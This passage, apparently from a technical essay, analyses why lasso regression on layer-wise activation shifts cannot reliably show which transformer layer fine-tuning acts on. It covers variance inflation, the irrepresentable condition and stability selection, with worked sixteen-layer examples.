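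The claim that tuning acts at layer 8 is closer to the second case, which accumulated shifts represent badly. If only a_8 mattered and there were no noise, the outcome would have no correlation with the shifts at layers 1 to 7. From layer 8 onward, its correlation with the shift at layer j would be 1/√j, which is 0.35 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 9 and 0.25 at layer 16, so layer 8 would rank first by very little.

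Using increments would make the regression easier to interpret but would not fully solve the problem, because an increment in length can differ from the length of the change that a layer adds. If the change at layer 9 is at right angles to the existing shift, even a fairly long one may barely alter the total length. A researcher could instead measure the difference between the two models' updates at each layer and use its length as the predictor. This would require new measurements, because those lengths can't be calculated from the sixteen accumulated lengths. The new lengths might also be strongly correlated with one another, especially if some prompts produce larger differences throughout the network.

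### Variance inflation

The usual way to measure how much correlation damages a regression is the variance inflation factor (VIF). To compute it for layer ℓ, regress that layer's predictor on the other fifteen and record R², the share of its variance that they explain. Then

VIF_ℓ = 1 / (1 − R²)

In ordinary least squares with n prompts, standardized predictors and noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of the layer's coefficient is about (σ²/n) × VIF_ℓ. A VIF of 16 therefore makes the standard error four times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) points out that as R² approaches 1, the variance can diverge even in a large dataset. For any fixed R² below 1, more data still helps, but the analyst may need a lot of it.

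As an example, take sixteen standardized predictors in which layers i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|, so that adjacent layers have correlation ρ and the correlation fades with distance. There are 80 prompts, and only layer 8 is truly related to the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.5σ. Under this pattern, a layer's two neighbours contain everything the other layers can reveal about it. The best linear prediction of x_ℓ is

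ρ (x_(ℓ−1) + x_(ℓ+1)) / (1 + ρ²)

which has R² = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²). The VIF of every layer except the first and last is therefore

(1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

The two end layers have only one neighbour each, and their VIF is 1/(1 − ρ²), about half as large when ρ is high.

| Correlation of adjacent layers (ρ) | VIF of layer 8 | Standard error of its coefficient, 80 prompts | Prompts needed for the precision of the first row |
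|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11σ | 80 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.35σ | about 760 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.49σ | about 1,560 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 1.12σ | about 7,960 |

At ρ = 0.95 the standard error is about as large as the true coefficient, and at 0.99 it is more than twice as large. These figures slightly understate the standard error, because estimating sixteen coefficients from 80 prompts adds some error.

The result is similar for the middle of the network under the accumulation model, where the VIF of layer ℓ is 2ℓ for every layer but the last, so layer 8 has a VIF of 16. *Persuasion Index* (2026), in a regression on features of persuasive text, follows the convention that a VIF above 5 deserves attention and one above 10 indicates a problem. In the example above, layer 8's VIF exceeds 5 when ρ is above 0.82 and exceeds 10 when ρ is above 0.90.

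The lasso reduces the variance of its coefficients by shrinking them, so these standard errors don't apply to it directly. But shrinkage doesn't add information about which of two neighbouring layers matters. *BLADE* (2026), a method that chooses layers for judging when a model can stop reasoning, shows how unstable such choices can be. Over ten runs on Qwen3-8B, two runs shared on average only 12% of the layers that either had chosen, though predictive performance hardly varied.

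### What a paper should report

A VIF depends only on the predictors, so an analyst can check for this problem before looking at the outcome. A paper that uses a sparse regression to locate fine-tuning should report:

- the full correlation matrix of the predictors that went into the regression, computed across prompts, with the number of prompts and the token or tokens measured;
- the VIF of every layer;
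- the mean and standard deviation of the shift length at each layer before standardizing, which would show whether a few layers dominate the accumulated shift;
- the correlations that remain after accounting for response length and type of prompt, since either could move all the layers together;
- the result of repeating the regression with increments in place of accumulated shifts.

For a study the size of Chaudhury's, with one outcome per pair, the shift lengths and outcomes would fit in a table of 80 rows and 17 columns. Publishing that table along with the response lengths and prompt types would let readers compute everything on the list.

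## What theory says about lasso selection when predictors are correlated

For some patterns of correlation, the lasso never finds the right layers, however large the sample, even though more data shrinks the standard errors that correlation inflates. Three papers identify these patterns: *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006); *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006); and *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Wainwright, 2009).

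All three papers concern the support, the set of predictors whose true coefficients are not zero. A method is selection consistent if the probability that it selects exactly the support approaches one as the data grow. The papers give essentially the same requirement for the lasso to be selection consistent, under different names. It is usually called the irrepresentable condition, which is Zhao and Yu's name for it.

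### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the shifts at a few true layers, plus noise. Let β_S be the list of these layers' coefficients and s the list of the coefficients' signs, each +1 or −1. Let C_SS be the table of correlations among the true layers, and C_jS the row of correlations between some irrelevant layer j and the true layers. We ignore the noise for now.

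As before, a predictor stays out if its average product with the remaining error is at most λ in absolute value. For a selected predictor, the product is exactly λ times the sign of its coefficient. If the lasso has selected exactly the true layers, with the right signs, the only remaining error comes from shrinkage. The rule for selected predictors is then

C_SS (β_S − β̂_S) = λ s

where β̂_S is the list of lasso coefficients. Solving for the amount of shrinkage gives

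β_S − β̂_S = λ C_SS⁻¹ s

Layer j's average product with the remaining error is C_jS (β_S − β̂_S), which equals λ C_jS C_SS⁻¹ s. This must be at most λ in absolute value, or layer j would enter the model. Dividing by λ leaves

|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1

The irrepresentable condition is the strict version, which requires the left-hand side (the layer's score) to be below 1 for every irrelevant layer. The row C_jS C_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing layer j's shift on the true layers' shifts. The score is the absolute value of the sum of these coefficients, after reversing the sign of each coefficient whose true layer has a negative effect.

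The lasso shrinks the coefficients of the true layers, which leaves part of each layer's effect unexplained. If an irrelevant layer is correlated with several true layers, the lasso can select it to account for their combined unexplained effects. Changing λ doesn't prevent this, because a smaller λ reduces the unexplained effects and the threshold for selecting a layer in the same proportion.

For a fixed number of predictors, Zhao and Yu proved that the lasso finds the right support and signs with probability approaching one if every score is below 1 and λ shrinks at a suitable rate. If a score stays at 1 or above, that probability does not approach one, even if someone who knew the answer picked the best λ for each sample. Wainwright showed that when the correlations in a given sample push a score above 1, the lasso's chance of getting both right is at most one half for any λ and any sample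 size, provided the noise is symmetric around zero.

To see how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it. With sixteen predictors, 93.7% did when two predictors were relevant, 44.9% when four were and 8.9% when eight were. These random matrices don't resemble the correlations between transformer layers, but the decline is still a reason for caution. The condition is easiest to satisfy when very few layers matter, but that is what a localization claim is supposed to establish.

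### The minimum-signal condition

The true coefficients must also be large enough to survive the shrinkage. From the equation for β_S − β̂_S, true layer k keeps its sign only if

|β_k| > λ |(C_SS⁻¹ s)_k|

A tiny λ would satisfy this if there were no noise, but with noise λ has to be large enough to keep the irrelevant layers out. Noise adds a random part to each layer's average product with the error, and an irrelevant layer stays out as long as that part is no larger than λ times the layer's margin, which is 1 minus its score. A small margin therefore requires a large λ, which in turn requires large true coefficients. In Wainwright's version of this result, λ must be at least of the order of σ√(log p / n) divided by the smallest margin, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the number of predictors and n the number of observations.

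Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, point out that the irrepresentable condition keeps the lasso from selecting irrelevant predictors, while the minimum-signal condition keeps it from dropping relevant ones.

The minimum-signal condition matters most when neighbouring layers have effects of opposite sign. Suppose layers 7 and 8 are the true layers, with correlation ρ and coefficients of opposite sign. Both entries of C_SS⁻¹ s then have absolute value 1/(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.95 each coefficient must exceed 20λ in absolute value. This case arises in a regression on accumulated shifts when only layer 8's increment has an effect, because that increment is layer 8's accumulated shift minus layer 7's. The lasso is therefore likely to miss the kind of effect people usually mean when they make a claim about a single layer.

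### One true layer

Return to the sixteen-layer example with correlations of ρ^|i−j|, 80 prompts and a coefficient of 0.5σ at layer 8 alone.

With a single true layer, every other layer's score is its correlation with that layer. Layers 7 and 9 have the highest score, ρ, so the irrepresentable condition holds for any ρ below 1. Zhao and Yu prove that under this pattern of correlations the condition holds for any set of true layers, provided ρ stays bounded away from 1. With enough data, the lasso would therefore select only layer 8.

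But with 80 prompts and ρ = 0.95, no choice of λ reliably keeps layer 8 in and layer 9 out. Once layer 8 is in, layer 9 stays out only if the random part of its average product is below λ(1 − ρ), or 0.05λ. A λ above about 0.5σ would remove layer 8 too, so this limit is at most about 0.025σ. The random part has a standard deviation of σ√((1 − ρ²)/n), or 0.035σ, so it often exceeds the limit.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann state their requirement for a strong enough signal in terms of partial correlations. The partial correlation between layer 8 and the outcome is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effects of the other fifteen layers. In the example, the simple correlation is 0.45, but the partial correlation is only 0.11 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.05 at ρ = 0.99. With 80 prompts, the sampling error of such a partial correlation is about 0.125. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proofs also assume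 that no variable is almost a linear combination of the others, because nearly singular correlation matrices are unsuitable for consistent selection.

### Two true layers with an irrelevant one between them

Now suppose that layers 7 and 9 both matter, with equal coefficients of the same sign, and layer 8 does not. Regressing layer 8's shift on the other two gives each a coefficient of ρ/(1 + ρ²), so layer 8's score is

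2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

This score is below 1 for any ρ below 1, so the condition holds. At ρ = 0.95, however, it is 0.9987, only 0.0013 below 1.

Such a small margin is useless in practice. If both true coefficients are 0.5σ, the largest λ that keeps both of those layers in the model is about 0.95σ, which leaves 0.00125σ of room for noise in layer 8's average product. With 80 prompts, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.025σ, which is 20 times the available room. Keeping layer 8 out of the model in 95% of samples would take at least 89,000 prompts.

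These figures assume that the sample correlations equal the true ones. But sample correlations vary, and with 80 prompts, layer 8's score would exceed 1 in about 41% of samples. Wainwright's result implies that the lasso has at most an even chance of finding the right two layers in those samples.

The lasso could also select layer 8 first. Layer 8's expected average product with the outcome is 0.950σ, compared with 0.951σ for layers 7 and 9, and it would outrank both in nearly a quarter of samples. In those samples, a fit with a large enough λ would have a single nonzero coefficient, at layer 8, the only one of the three layers that doesn't matter.

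Simulations also show that the lasso does little better when the condition barely holds than when it fails. Zhao and Yu simulated 100 designs with 32 predictors, five of them relevant, and very little noise. The lasso almost always found the right model somewhere along its path when the smallest margin was above 0.2, and almost never when it was below −0.3. The success rate rose most steeply around zero.

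In *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated 100 observations of 200 equally correlated predictors, ten of them relevant. They concluded that there is "little hope" of recovering the exact set of relevant predictors from the lasso's path when the correlation is high. Yet the true correlations in their design satisfy the irrepresentable condition. At a correlation of 0.95, every irrelevant predictor has a score of 0.995, just below the condition's limit of 1.

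### A layer that combines two others

The condition fails outright when an irrelevant layer combines the shifts of several true ones. Let two layers have uncorrelated shifts x_a and x_b that both affect the outcome with coefficient β, and let a third layer's shift be their standardized sum:

x_c = (x_a + x_b) / √2

The regression of x_c on the other two has coefficients of 0.71 each, so the third layer's score is 1.41. The lasso selects the wrong layer here no matter how many prompts there are. The true model's coefficients have a total size of 2β, while a coefficient of 1.41β on the third layer alone gives exactly the same predictions at a lower penalty. Without noise, the lasso would select only the third layer for any λ small enough to select anything.

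In a simple model where each layer adds an independent amount to the shift's length, accumulation alone would not produce this pattern, because every irrelevant layer's score stays below 1. But switching the regression from accumulated shifts to each layer's own update could introduce it. Suppose tuning changes the updates at layers 5 and 10, and layer 12's update changes in response to both. The lasso could then select layer 12 even though tuning did not change layer 12's weights.

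When the sum is exact, the two explanations make identical predictions, so no regression can distinguish them. In Zhao and Yu's example, the third predictor was two thirds of the first, plus two thirds of the second, plus one third of an independent variable, which gives it a score of 4/3. The outcome depended only on the first two predictors, with coefficients of 2 and 3 and noise of variance 1. With 1,000 observations, the lasso selected the third predictor first and kept it as λ fell. This is more damaging to the lasso than the exact case, because ordinary least squares would have easily identified the right predictors, with all three standard errors below 0.1. When Zhao and Yu changed the first coefficient to −2, the third predictor's score fell to zero and the lasso selected the right model at a suitable λ.

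This can happen even when no two predictors are strongly correlated. In an example from Gauraha and Parui, four relevant predictors are uncorrelated with one another, and a fifth, irrelevant predictor has the same correlation with each. If all four effects have the same sign, the irrelevant predictor's score is four times that correlation, so the condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.25. A researcher who checks only for high correlations between pairs of layers could miss this failure.

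### The chance of choosing a neighbour

When only layer 8 matters, the error rate is easy to calculate. As λ falls from a high value, the first layer to enter the model is the one whose average product with the outcome is largest in absolute value. If the lasso selects only one layer, it selects this one, as the optimality conditions showed for Chaudhury's fit.

Let z_8 and z_9 be the average products for layers 8 and 9. If layer 8's true coefficient is β, the expected values are β and ρβ, so layer 8 leads by β(1 − ρ) on average. The difference between the two standardized predictors has variance 2(1 − ρ), so noise gives the lead a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). With normal noise, the probability that layer 9 beats layer 8 is therefore

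Φ(−(β/σ) √(n(1 − ρ)/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the chance for one given neighbour. Layer 7 has the same chance, and more distant layers sometimes win too. The table shows the results for β = 0.5σ. In the first two columns of results, n is 80.

| Correlation of adjacent layers (ρ) | Chance that layer 9 beats layer 8 | Chance that layer 8 enters first (approximate) | Prompts needed to cut layer 9's chance to 5% |
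|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16% | 64% | about 217 |
| 0.95 | 24% | 45% | about 433 |
| 0.99 | 38% | 18% | about 2,165 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the lasso would start with the wrong layer more than half the time. The example also assumes a fairly strong signal, since layer 8 explains 20% of the variance in the outcome. If layer 8's coefficient were 0.25σ, it would explain about 6%, layer 9's chance of being selected first would rise from 24% to 36%, and every prompt count in the last column would quadruple.

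Cross-validation does little to prevent lasso from selecting the wrong layer. At ρ = 0.95, a model that uses layer 9 explains 18% of the variance instead of 20%, and its prediction error is only 2.4% higher. On 80 fresh prompts, the expected difference in error would be about 0.7 times its standard error.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that choosing the λ that predicts best can make the lasso include irrelevant predictors. In their example, only one pair of predictors is correlated, yet the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches one as the number of predictors grows with the sample size. Even with a fixed number of predictors, the chance of including irrelevant ones doesn't go to zero. A larger λ, the usual remedy, removes weak extra layers but can't correct the choice of layer 9 over layer 8.

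### When a different method would help

*Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) distinguishes limits of the lasso from limits of the data. No method can reliably detect true coefficients smaller than order σ/√n, even when the predictors are uncorrelated. The irrepresentable condition comes from requiring the lasso specifically to succeed.

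The data limit how accurately any method can choose between neighbouring layers. Suppose an analyst knows that exactly one of layers 8 and 9 matters, considers them equally likely, and knows both β and σ. With normal noise, the best rule is to choose the layer whose predictions are closer to the outcomes. For standardized predictors and a positive β, that is the layer with the larger average product with the outcome, which is also the lasso's choice. At ρ = 0.95 with 80 prompts, no method can have an error rate below 24%, averaged over the two possibilities. A better selection method therefore could not reduce this error, though it could avoid the failure with a combined layer.

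#### The adaptive lasso

The adaptive lasso, which Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, proposed, gives each coefficient its own penalty. The analyst first estimates the coefficients by another method, such as least squares, and then minimizes

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − Σ_ℓ β_ℓ x_iℓ)² + λ Σ_ℓ |β_ℓ| / |β̃_ℓ|^γ

where β̃_ℓ is the first estimate and γ is a positive number. Predictors with small first estimates get large penalties. As the data grow, the penalties on irrelevant predictors increase without limit relative to those on relevant ones. Zou proved that for a fixed number of predictors, none of them an exact combination of the others, the method is selection consistent at a suitable λ without the irrepresentable condition. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) likewise notes that the adaptive lasso, or dropping small lasso coefficients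 and refitting, can improve selection under much weaker conditions than the lasso needs.

Zou tested this on a design that violated the condition, with three relevant predictors and one irrelevant one. The lasso's path contained the true model in 55% of simulated datasets with 60 observations, and in 53% with 300 observations and less noise. For the adaptive lasso, with γ chosen by cross-validation, the rate rose from 67% in the first setting to 100% in the second.

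The adaptive lasso would probably fix Zhao and Yu's example, but it would not help much with neighbouring layers. At ρ = 0.95, its first estimates, which come from least squares, are so imprecise that layer 9 would get a larger coefficient than the true layer in about 35% of samples. The adaptive lasso would then penalize the true layer more heavily. Zou suggests taking the first estimates from ridge regression when predictors are strongly correlated, because they are more stable. But ridge regression tends to give neighbouring layers similar coefficients, which lead to similar penalties and make the method behave more like the ordinary lasso.

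A low signal-to-noise ratio is another reason for doubt. Zou compared predictive accuracy at several ratios, and the ordinary lasso did better in all four comparisons at the lowest two, 0.40 and 0.59. The ratio in the layer 8 example is lower still, at 0.25.

#### The elastic net

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, (λ₂/2) Σ_ℓ β_ℓ², to the lasso's objective. Consider just layers 8 and 9, and suppose that both receive positive coefficients. Subtracting one optimality condition from the other gives

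β̂_8 − β̂_9 = (z_8 − z_9) / (1 − ρ + λ₂)

Without the ridge penalty, the denominator is 0.05 at ρ = 0.95, so a small difference between z_8 and z_9 makes the coefficients differ by twenty times as much. With λ₂ = 0.5, the denominator is 0.55. If σ = 1, λ = 0.1 and the average products equal their expected values of 0.5 and 0.475, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.40 and 0, while the elastic net gives 0.18 and 0.14.

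The elastic net is no improvement for a reader who wants the exact support, because it selects two layers when only layer 8 matters in this example. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, it also failed to select the right model consistently when the predictors were highly correlated. It is probably better than the lasso for a reader who wants evidence about where tuning acts. Two similar coefficients at adjacent layers indicate that the layers' effects can't be separated with these data, while the lasso's coefficient of 0.40 next to a zero gives no such indication. But the similar coefficients are not evidence that both layers matter, because the ridge penalty would produce them even if only one did.

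#### Factor adjustment

Fan and colleagues proposed removing the correlation before selecting anything. Their method, FarmSelect, assumes that a few hidden factors cause most of the correlation:

x_i = B f_i + u_i

Here x_i is the list of predictors for observation i, f_i is the list of factors, B is the table of how strongly each predictor depends on each factor, and u_i is the remainder. The method estimates the factors by principal component analysis, then fits a penalized regression on the remainders, with the factors as additional, unpenalized predictors. Selection becomes much easier if the remainders are only weakly correlated. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, FarmSelect consistently found the true model, while the lasso and elastic net did not.

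Differences between prompts could act as such a factor, but accumulation would still keep neighbouring layers correlated. Under the earlier model, in which the factor and accumulation each account for half the variance, removing the factor would lower the correlation between layers 8 and 9 only from 0.97 to 0.94.

Even a large drop in correlation may not make it easier to choose between neighbouring layers. In the sixteen-layer example with ρ = 0.95, subtracting each prompt's average over the layers as the common factor lowers the correlation between layers 8 and 9 to 0.63. But this subtracts the same number from both predictors, so the difference between them is unchanged, and only that difference can show which of the two matters. The chance that layer 9 beats layer 8 is still 24%. Factor adjustment is more useful for reducing false selections that a common factor causes in layers far from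 the true one.

### What one selected layer supports

Theory supports concluding that the selected layer is the true one only under assumptions that a lasso fit can't verify. The outcome must depend linearly on the shifts, every irrelevant layer must have a score well below 1, and the true coefficients must be large compared with the noise. The analyst can't calculate the scores without already knowing which layers matter and the signs of their effects.

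The analyst can, however, calculate the scores for hypothetical answers. With sixteen layers, there are 120 possible true pairs, and the two effects in each pair can have the same sign or opposite signs, which makes 240 cases. The correlation matrix of the predictors is enough to compute the scores in all of them. Any case in which the selected layer's score is near or above 1 is an alternative explanation that the lasso can't rule out. This check would take a few lines of code, and a paper that claims localization from a lasso should include it.

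Theory also offers weaker guarantees, but they don't show that the lasso selects exactly the right layers. Hesterberg and colleagues suggest using the lasso as a filter because, under suitable conditions, its sequence of models contains the true one with high probability, along with some irrelevant predictors. That supports keeping a generous set of layers for further study, but gives no reason to discard fifteen of the sixteen. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) relaxes the irrepresentable condition, but guarantees only a limit on the number of selected predictors and on the size of the effects the lasso misses.

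The formula for neighbours implies that, with 80 prompts and a coefficient of 0.5σ, any layer whose correlation with the true layer exceeds about 0.73 has more than a 5% chance of outranking it. If the true layer is layer 8, layers 2 to 14 exceed that correlation when ρ = 0.95, and all sixteen layers do when ρ = 0.99.

For a study like Chaudhury's, then, a single nonzero coefficient at layer 8 is at most evidence that the outcome is associated with the size of the shift somewhere in a broad range of consecutive layers. Even that conclusion requires first showing that the shifts predict the outcome at all.

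## Stability selection: refitting on random halves of the data

A lasso fitted to 80 prompts reports one set of layers and gives no hint of how easily other prompts could have led to a different set. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed refitting the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the predictors that it selects most often. For layers, the procedure is:

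1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half and record which layers it selects. The analyst can fix λ in advance or lower it until a chosen number of layers, q, has entered.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each layer, compute the share of halves in which the lasso selected it.
5. Keep the layers whose share reaches a threshold π, such as 0.9.

In a study like Chaudhury's, step 1 should draw response pairs. If the regression had 1,280 rows, one for each combination of pair and layer, random halves of the rows would contain mostly the same pairs, and the selections would look more stable than they are.

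Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could predict vitamin production only by chance. A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. But shuffling also broke any correlation between the shuffled genes and the six unshuffled ones, so the test included no irrelevant predictor that closely tracks a relevant one, as layer 9 does.

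### The bound on false selections

The method comes with a guarantee. Let V be the number of irrelevant predictors that pass the threshold, p the number of predictors, and q the average number selected per half. Under assumptions discussed below,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With sixteen layers, two selections per fit and a threshold of 0.9, the procedure would keep at most 4/(0.8 × 16) = 0.31 irrelevant layers on average.

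That is a weak guarantee, because sixteen is a small number of predictors for this formula. With four selections per fit, the bound is 1.25 false layers. The strictest setting that still selects a layer in every fit is one selection per fit with a threshold of 100%. It gives a bound of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is still above the usual 5% level. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making q, the number of selections per fit, large enough for every relevant predictor to be selected. An analyst who sets q to 1 to get a good bound therefore assumes that one layer is enough.

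Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, give a short proof that also shows where the guarantee can fail. The procedure randomly splits the prompts into two halves, runs the lasso on each, and repeats this for many splits. For a given layer, let f be the share of halves in which the lasso selects it, and g the share of splits in which the lasso selects it in both halves. The share of splits in which the lasso selects it in neither half is 1 − 2f + g. This can't be negative, so g is at least 2f − 1. For example, a layer selected in 90% of halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of splits.

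Now let w be the probability that the lasso selects this layer from a fresh sample of half the size. The two halves of a split contain different prompts, so the expected value of g is w². By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has mean w² reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most

w² / (2π − 1)

This holds for any layer and any selection method. To derive the bound on E(V), suppose that no irrelevant layer has a selection probability above the average, q/p. Each irrelevant layer then adds at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1) to E(V), and there are at most p such layers, so E(V) ≤ q²/((2π − 1)p).

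### Why neighbouring layers break the assumption

Meinshausen and Bühlmann justify that last step with two assumptions. The first, which is mild, is that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing. The second is exchangeability, which roughly means that the irrelevant predictors are interchangeable to the selection method. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) states that all irrelevant predictors therefore have the same probability of selection.

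Layers near a true layer violate this assumption. If layer 8 is the true one and adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.95, layer 9 has a correlation of 0.95 with it and layer 16 only 0.66, so the lasso will select layer 9 by mistake much more often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but they found that the bound held up well in their numerical examples with real data.

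Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions but bound a different quantity. Their theorem limits the expected number of selected predictors that have a low selection probability (at most θ), whether or not those predictors are relevant. They suggest setting θ to the average selection probability, q/p, which is 6.25% with one selection per fit and sixteen layers.

In the running example, with ρ = 0.95 and halves of 40 prompts, layer 9 would enter first in about 12% of halves. Its selection probability is above the average, so the bound on low-probability layers doesn't count it. A researcher could therefore quote a reassuring bound that leaves out the most likely mistake, selecting layer 9.

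Shah and Samworth also tighten their bound by assuming that, for each low-probability predictor, the distribution of g has a single peak. With 50 pairs of halves, two selections per fit and a threshold of 0.9, this lowers the bound from 0.31 to about 0.11, but the bound still leaves out the neighbours.

The inequality for a single layer is more useful here, at least in a worked example where the selection probabilities are known. Layer 9's chance of passing the 0.9 threshold is at most 0.12²/0.8, or about 2%, so stability selection would rarely select the wrong neighbour. But layer 8 would enter first in only about 30% of halves, so its chance of passing is at most about 11%, and usually no layer would pass.

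### How correlated predictors split the vote

Shah and Samworth found that the method lost power in simulations when correlations reached 0.75 or more, although it still recovered a sizeable part of the signal at 0.9. One cause is vote splitting. If several predictors carry the same information, the lasso picks one in one half and another in the next, so none reaches the threshold.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this happens in a simple case. An outcome depends on a hidden variable Z and on an observed variable X₃:

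y = β Z + X₃ + noise

The coefficient β is slightly above 1, so Z matters more than X₃. The analyst can't observe Z, but has two proxies, X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus a little independent noise. As the sample grows and the proxies' noise shrinks at a suitable rate, the first two predictors to enter the lasso are X₁ and X₃ about half the time, and X₂ and X₃ the other half.

When each fit selects two variables, stability selection therefore selects each proxy in about 50% of fits and X₃ in nearly 100%. With any threshold well above 50%, it keeps X₃, the weaker predictor, and discards both proxies for the stronger one.

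The theorem describes a tendency in very large samples, so it can't be used to calculate rates for 80 prompts. Its stated conditions require more than 40,000 observations in each half. Faletto and Bien's simulation is closer to practice. It used 200 observations of 100 predictors: ten proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, ten weaker predictors that truly affected the outcome, and 80 irrelevant ones. The hidden variable had a coefficient of 1.5, and the weaker predictors had coefficients from 1 down to 0.32.

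Across 1,000 such datasets, stability selection tended to select the weaker predictors and none of the ten proxies. For most model sizes, this made its predictions worse than those of an ordinary lasso with the same number of predictors. Yet in most of the datasets, every fit to a random half included at least one proxy. Stability selection did not use this information because it counted the votes for each proxy separately.

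Layers could produce the same pattern. Suppose tuning makes one important change at layer 6, and layers 7 to 11 carry it forward in the residual stream with small additions of their own. The shift lengths at layers 6 to 11 are then noisy measurements of the same change. Suppose also that layer 1 has a small separate effect and that each fit selects two layers. Layer 1 has no close substitute, so it could be selected in nearly every half. If the other selection is spread evenly over layers 6 to 11, each of them would be selected in about 17% of the halves. The analyst would report a stable effect at layer 1 and miss the larger one at layer 6.

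Early layers may have this advantage in general. In the simple accumulation model, neighbouring layers become more alike with depth, so the refits would alternate more between similar layers later in the network, lowering each one's selection frequency.

### How many prompts a single layer needs

Even without a hidden common cause, halving the data makes neighbouring layers harder to tell apart. At ρ = 0.95, going from 80 prompts to 40 lowers the chance that layer 8 ranks above layer 9 from 76% to 69%. To enter first, layer 8 must also rank above layer 7 and every other layer, so its share of first entries falls to about 30%.

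The table gives approximate average shares when each fit selects one layer. "Prompts" is the number of prompts in the whole dataset, and each fit uses half of them.

| Prompts | Layer 8 beats layer 9 | Layer 8 enters first | Layer 7, 8 or 9 enters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 69% | 30% | 53% |
| 200 | 79% | 51% | 76% |
| 400 | 87% | 71% | 91% |
| 870 | 95% | 90% | 99% |

A block of layers 7 to 9 can pass a 0.9 threshold with about 400 prompts, while layer 8 alone needs more than twice as many. (These are averages over datasets, so a layer or block with an average share of exactly 90% would still miss the threshold in many of them.)

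With 80 prompts, the three-layer block would usually fail too. A block would have to run from about layer 3 to layer 13 for the first selection to fall inside it 90% of the time. At this correlation and signal strength, 80 prompts can therefore support only the claim that the effect lies somewhere in about eleven of the sixteen layers, which barely localizes it.

Allowing more selections per fit would raise these shares but weaken the bound. Going from one selection to two makes the bound four times as large.

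### Counting votes by block

Meinshausen and Bühlmann noted that an analyst could track how often the lasso selects at least one of a set of related predictors. Faletto and Bien develop this into cluster stability selection. The analyst first divides the predictors into clusters. The lasso still runs on the individual predictors, but a cluster counts as selected in a run if the lasso selects any of its members, and the method keeps the clusters selected in enough runs. For prediction, Faletto and Bien combine each cluster's members into a weighted average, for example with weights proportional to how often the lasso selected each one.

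In their simulation, this corrected the ranking and improved predictions. However, they gave the method the correct clusters, which were easy to separate because the ten proxies had correlations of 0.9 with one another and no correlation with anything else.

Layers have no such gaps. If an analyst groups layers 7 to 9 and layers 10 to 12, layers 9 and 10 are in different blocks but are as similar as layers 8 and 9, so votes can still split between them. Finding the clusters with an algorithm may not help either. When Faletto and Bien applied their method to genetic markers in 1,058 plants, they joined markers linked by a chain of correlations of at least 0.5. With adjacent correlations of 0.95, the same rule would put all sixteen layers into one cluster.

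The analyst also has to fix the block boundaries before looking at the votes. Adding a layer to a block can raise the block's share but never lower it, and a block of all sixteen layers passes whenever the lasso selects anything. An analyst who widens a block until its share reaches 0.9 learns how wide the block needs to be in that dataset, but can't claim the error bound, which applies to a block chosen in advance.

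Faletto and Bien prove that the bounds still hold when clusters replace predictors. The bounds are therefore weaker when there are few blocks. Under the original assumptions, with one selection per fit and a threshold of 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most 0.08 for sixteen separate layers and 0.25 for five blocks.

### Several interchangeable answers

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids fixed clusters by replacing the yes-or-no vote with a measure of how well the selected predictors can substitute for a given predictor. For a single layer, the method regresses its shift on the shifts of the layers selected in one half and records R², the share of its variance that they explain. The layer's stability is the average R² over all the halves. R² is 1 if the lasso selected the layer itself, and nearly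 1 if it instead selected a layer with a very highly correlated shift, a case that ordinary stability selection would count as 0.

Take ρ = 0.95 and suppose the votes split evenly among layers 7, 8 and 9, with one selection per half. Each layer has an ordinary share of 33%. On the new measure, layer 8's stability is

(0.9025 + 1 + 0.9025) / 3 = 0.94

and that of layers 7 and 9 is 0.91. All three pass a threshold of 0.9.

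The measure scores a set of layers by the worst-supported combination of their shifts. Layers 7 and 8 each score above 0.9 alone, but the pair scores no more than about 0.03, because the regression never selected both on the same half and the difference between their shifts has almost no support. The method therefore returns three alternative models with one layer each, instead of one model with all three layers.

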